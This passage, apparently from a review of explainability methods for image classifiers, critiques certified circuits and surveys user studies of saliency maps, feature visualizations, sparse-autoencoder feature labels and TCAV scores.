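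On ImageNet-A, the circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour. The full network classifies 7 per cent of these photographs correctly and the circuits 94 per cent, so their answers must differ on at least 87 per cent. A faithful circuit would repeat most of the network's errors. The circuits may contain units that respond to real crocodile features, but they don't explain why the full network failed to recognise the animal.

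The ImageNet-O figure is even harder to interpret as a success. The photographs show objects outside every ImageNet category, and Anani and colleagues don't explain how they assigned each photograph to a category. A circuit that predicts "crocodile" for a photograph without a crocodile is wrong, yet the test apparently counts such predictions as correct 98 per cent of the time.

Neither the main results nor the appendix reports how often a circuit predicts its own category for photographs of the other 99 categories. This false alarm rate would be easy to measure, and it would show whether the crocodile circuit, for example, recognises crocodiles or is just biased towards predicting them.

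Other details make the ImageNet gain less impressive. The 95 per cent comes from the same 50 photographs per category that the program used to find the circuit. The gain also depends on how the program scores units. When it ranked units by activation instead of relevance, certified circuits reached 82 per cent and ordinary ones 80. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about 2 points on any collection.

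Voting seems to do more than average out noise. Keeping every unit selected in more than half the rounds gave better accuracy than an ordinary circuit but clearly worse accuracy than the 0.95 threshold. Anani and colleagues examined the circuit for digital watches to see what the threshold removes. The certified units respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the units on which the program abstained respond to hands and wrists.

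They regard removing such units as a benefit because wrists aren't part of a watch. But it could be a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts, because if the network partly recognises watches by the wrist, a faithful circuit should include the wrist units. The program would tend to drop them when only some of the photographs show a wrist, and keep them when nearly all do. Likewise, in the melanoma network, it would be most likely to drop units for ink when only some of the photographs show ink.

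## Studies of whether people can use the explanations

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. A printout of every weight in the melanoma network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict a diagnosis. An explanation can also be convincing but unfaithful, which is harder to notice. If the network relies on violet ink but a saliency map highlights the mole, a dermatologist may well find the map convincing, because they would look at the mole too. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between how much information an explanation contains and how much of it people can understand.

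To find out what people learn from an explanation, researchers give them a task with a right answer. There are four main designs:

- Participants study some of a classifier's predictions, then predict its output on new images.
- Participants see a prediction with its explanation and judge whether the prediction is correct.
- Participants try to work out which shortcut a biased classifier uses.
- Participants look at images that activate a unit and predict what else will activate it.

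### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers on seven new images, then repeated this twice with other images. Some participants also saw attribution maps while studying. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map might have given the answer away. A control group studied maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the classifier.

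There were three scenarios, each with two categories. In the first, InceptionV1 had learned to tell huskies from wolves partly by backgrounds such as snow. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox scenarios, the network got half the images shown wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's answer in the last test.

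| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient × pixel value | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
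| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The researchers measure a map's usefulness by dividing accuracy with the map by accuracy without it. In the last test on huskies, accuracy was 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without a map, which gives a score of 1.34. Across all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

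The husky result is good evidence that people can use attribution maps to discover a shortcut without being told about it. But snow is an easy shortcut to find because it is visible in the photographs and everyone can name it. Adebayo and colleagues' tests with planted features suggest that maps help much less when the feature is missing from the images or hard to see, such as a blurred background.

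To explain the failure on foxes, Colin and colleagues first compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured by deleting the highest-scoring pixels. The two were weakly related at most, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. A good deletion score is therefore a poor reason to expect a map to help anyone. This doesn't show that faithful maps are worse for readers, because deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

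A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two categories. If the maps for both foxes highlight the ears, a reader learns that ears matter but not which shape of ear belongs to which fox. This explanation makes sense because a map shows only where the evidence is. However, it rests on only three pairs of categories, and the foxes may differ from the other pairs in some other relevant way.

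### Spotting the classifier's mistakes

People often want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe a prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations do help, with 950 participants split evenly across 19 studies. The researchers hid the category names, and many photographs showed bird species most people can't identify, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

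In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With maps of ImageNet photographs, they accepted 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. These results suggest that the maps did little to help participants tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The researchers go further, calling this confirmation bias and concluding that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and people who tend to believe computers anyway would have given similar answers.

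In the main task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different category, and chose the correct category. In a variant, they chose the category they thought the network had predicted. Guessing at random would be correct 25 per cent of the time in both tasks. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM on birds.

| What participants had to identify | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
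|---|---|---|
| The correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| The network's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network was wrong, participants could identify its choice about half the time, but they did no better than guessing at finding the correct species. A faithful map could easily produce this result, because it shows the evidence the network used even when the answer is wrong. A reader would have to know something about birds to see that the evidence is bad. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would involve experts or the real users of a classifier. Their groups were also small for such variable scores. The 71.2 per cent has a standard deviation of 33 points between participants, so the margin of error for 50 people is about 9 points.

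### Ratings, named objects and stated questions

Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than testing whether they can use it, but the answers are harder to interpret. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from three differently trained networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A convincing but unfaithful map could score well on both questions. People may also misjudge their own understanding. In the *HIVE* studies, participants' average rating of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their results. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

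*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a study in which 200 participants saw saliency maps for photographs containing at least two objects and had to say which object the model was focusing on. The researchers had named the target object to the model but not to the participants, so each answer could be marked right or wrong. This tests whether a map makes its target clear. It can't test faithfulness, because a map that outlined the named object would do well however the model had recognised it.

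Readers may also misunderstand a saliency map because nobody has told them which question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions by whether they concern one category alone or compare it with an alternative, and by whether they concern a narrow category or a broad group. "Why a sports car?", "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" and "Why a car?" may therefore each need a different map.

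They propose a faithfulness score for each kind of comparison. For example, to test a map that explains why the network preferred a sports car to a convertible, a program blacks out the highlighted pixels in steps and measures how far the two probabilities shift towards the convertible. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 on comparisons of this kind and integrated gradients scored 13.5. The best method, which integrates gradients through several layers, scored 25.1.

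The paper's subtitle describes the framework as "human aligned", but its experiments have no human participants. They test whether a map is a faithful answer to a stated question, not whether stating the question helps the reader. The fox task would be a good way to test whether it helps. A map for "kit fox and not red fox" might remove features that the two animals share, but it would still show only where the remaining evidence is.

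### Agreement with experts

In medicine, researchers often compare saliency maps with the areas experts mark. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites a comparison of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays, in which Grad-CAM located disease best but all seven did poorly against a human expert benchmark.

Poor agreement between a map and radiologists has at least two possible causes. The map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something other than the disease, such as a hospital tag. In the second case, a map that agreed with the radiologists would be wrong. Good agreement doesn't show that a map represents the network accurately, because a program that found diseased areas without using the network at all would also match the experts well. Such comparisons measure plausibility, which *AI-Generated Images* (2026) defines as how well an explanation matches what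 people perceive as meaningful.

That study asked people to mark points in machine-made images and compared the marks with attribution maps for programs that detect such images. Agreement was lower for images from DALL-E 2, an older image generator. The researchers conclude that people and detectors rely on different flaws in these images. They may be right, but their conclusion assumes that the maps are faithful to the detectors, which agreement with people can't establish. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) uses a similar design with seven artworks and measures plausibility in two steps. Participants marked the regions relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven saliency maps.

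People and networks can also need different parts of an image for the same task. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), both had to recognise facial expressions from a limited share of the pixels. People did worse than the network with 6 per cent of the pixels, but made no mistakes with more than 45 per cent, when the network was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Pixels that are enough for a classifier may therefore not be enough for a person, and vice versa.

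### Testing the labels in a circuit

The accuracy of a circuit diagram depends on the labels on its units. Researchers base these labels on photographs that strongly activate the units or on generated images called feature visualizations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of image in InceptionV1. Participants studied images of one kind for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

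Participants were right 92 per cent of the time after seeing photographs and 82 per cent after seeing generated images, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. This experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. The task was easy because the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least.

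Photographs might still mislead people about what causes a unit to activate. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, for instance, so photographs may not show which of the two matters. Supporters of feature visualization argue that generated images separate them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering different parts of a photograph with a square and asking people which version would activate the unit more.

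Participants who saw generated images were right 67 per cent of the time, and those who saw photographs or other kinds of example were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time. Participants who saw no examples were right 60 per cent of the time, probably in part because people can guess which region of a photograph matters. Generated images therefore had no clear advantage over other examples in the kind of task that should suit them best, and no type of example helped much.

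A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. Participants shown photographs as examples scored about 80 per cent for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve scores.

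The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by having participants compare photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were generated images. This matters for circuits because a unit can belong to a circuit even when its activation is far below its maximum. Someone who labels the unit "wheel" from its top nine photographs may not know what it responds to in the images used to trace the circuit.

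Scores on even the easy version of the task overstate what people understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about it. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the images that activate the unit least and rule out an answer that resembled them. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. The improvement over the new baselines is therefore larger for the transformer, at about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

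The 2026 study therefore used two other tasks. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature, then either clicked where it would be active in a new photograph or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the researchers chose those with the highest attribution scores for particular predictions. Clicks scored 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size, on a scale where 50 is chance.

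The features of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, had the lowest click score, yet participants were most confident when describing them. This is direct evidence that people can be confident in a wrong label. One weakness of the click scores is that the researchers took the correct location from an attribution map, though a second attribution method gave broadly the same ranking of models.

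Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted an automatic test for features from sparse autoencoders. A language model reads captions of image patches alongside the feature's activations and proposes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

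They report checking this score in a user survey. They also found that it didn't correlate with the usual measures of autoencoder quality, such as how few features are active at once, and that those measures didn't correlate with one another. An autoencoder that does better on one of these measures may therefore produce labels that are no easier to understand.

### Reading a whole circuit or a TCAV score

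The experiments on labels test one unit or feature at a time. None gave participants a whole visual circuit and asked what the network would do. That is harder because the reader has to understand every unit as well as the connections. If a reader had an 80 per cent chance of understanding each unit, independently of the others, they would understand all four units in the hand-found car circuit 41 per cent of the time, and all 15 units that Cross-Layer Attribution selected about 4 per cent of the time.

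The *HIVE* studies offer some indirect evidence about explanations with several steps. The ProtoTree classifier makes up to ten comparisons between a photograph and stored image patches. Participants in a pilot study found this overwhelming, so the researchers showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two comparisons. Participants then chose the correct species 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

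Participants scored 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple decision tree, so following the steps was apparently not the main problem. But their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06). A circuit could fail in the same way if what a reader sees in a unit differs from what the unit responds to. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that detailed ratings of this kind are unreliable, so the exact correlation deserves less weight than the low accuracy.

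The reader of a TCAV score does not have to name the concept, because the researcher has already named it. But the reader could easily take a score of 0.9 for ink, which is a share of photographs, to mean that ink accounts for 90 per cent of the diagnosis.

None of the user studies described here tested whether people make this mistake. The nearest evidence is an experiment that Colin and colleagues cited in 2021, in which participants had to find the features that biased a classifier of synthetic images. They did no better with concept-based explanations than with no explanation. A named concept therefore may not make an explanation clear, but the experiment doesn't show how people interpret TCAV scores.

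Most participants in the larger studies were paid online workers who spent 5 to 15 minutes on the task, whereas Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying units. Experience made no difference when Borowski and colleagues asked people to match images to units, but it could matter far more for reading weights or recognising a medical shortcut. The low scores may therefore underestimate what a specialist could learn from a circuit or a saliency map. The high score for huskies may also overestimate how much a doctor would learn about a shortcut less obvious than snow.
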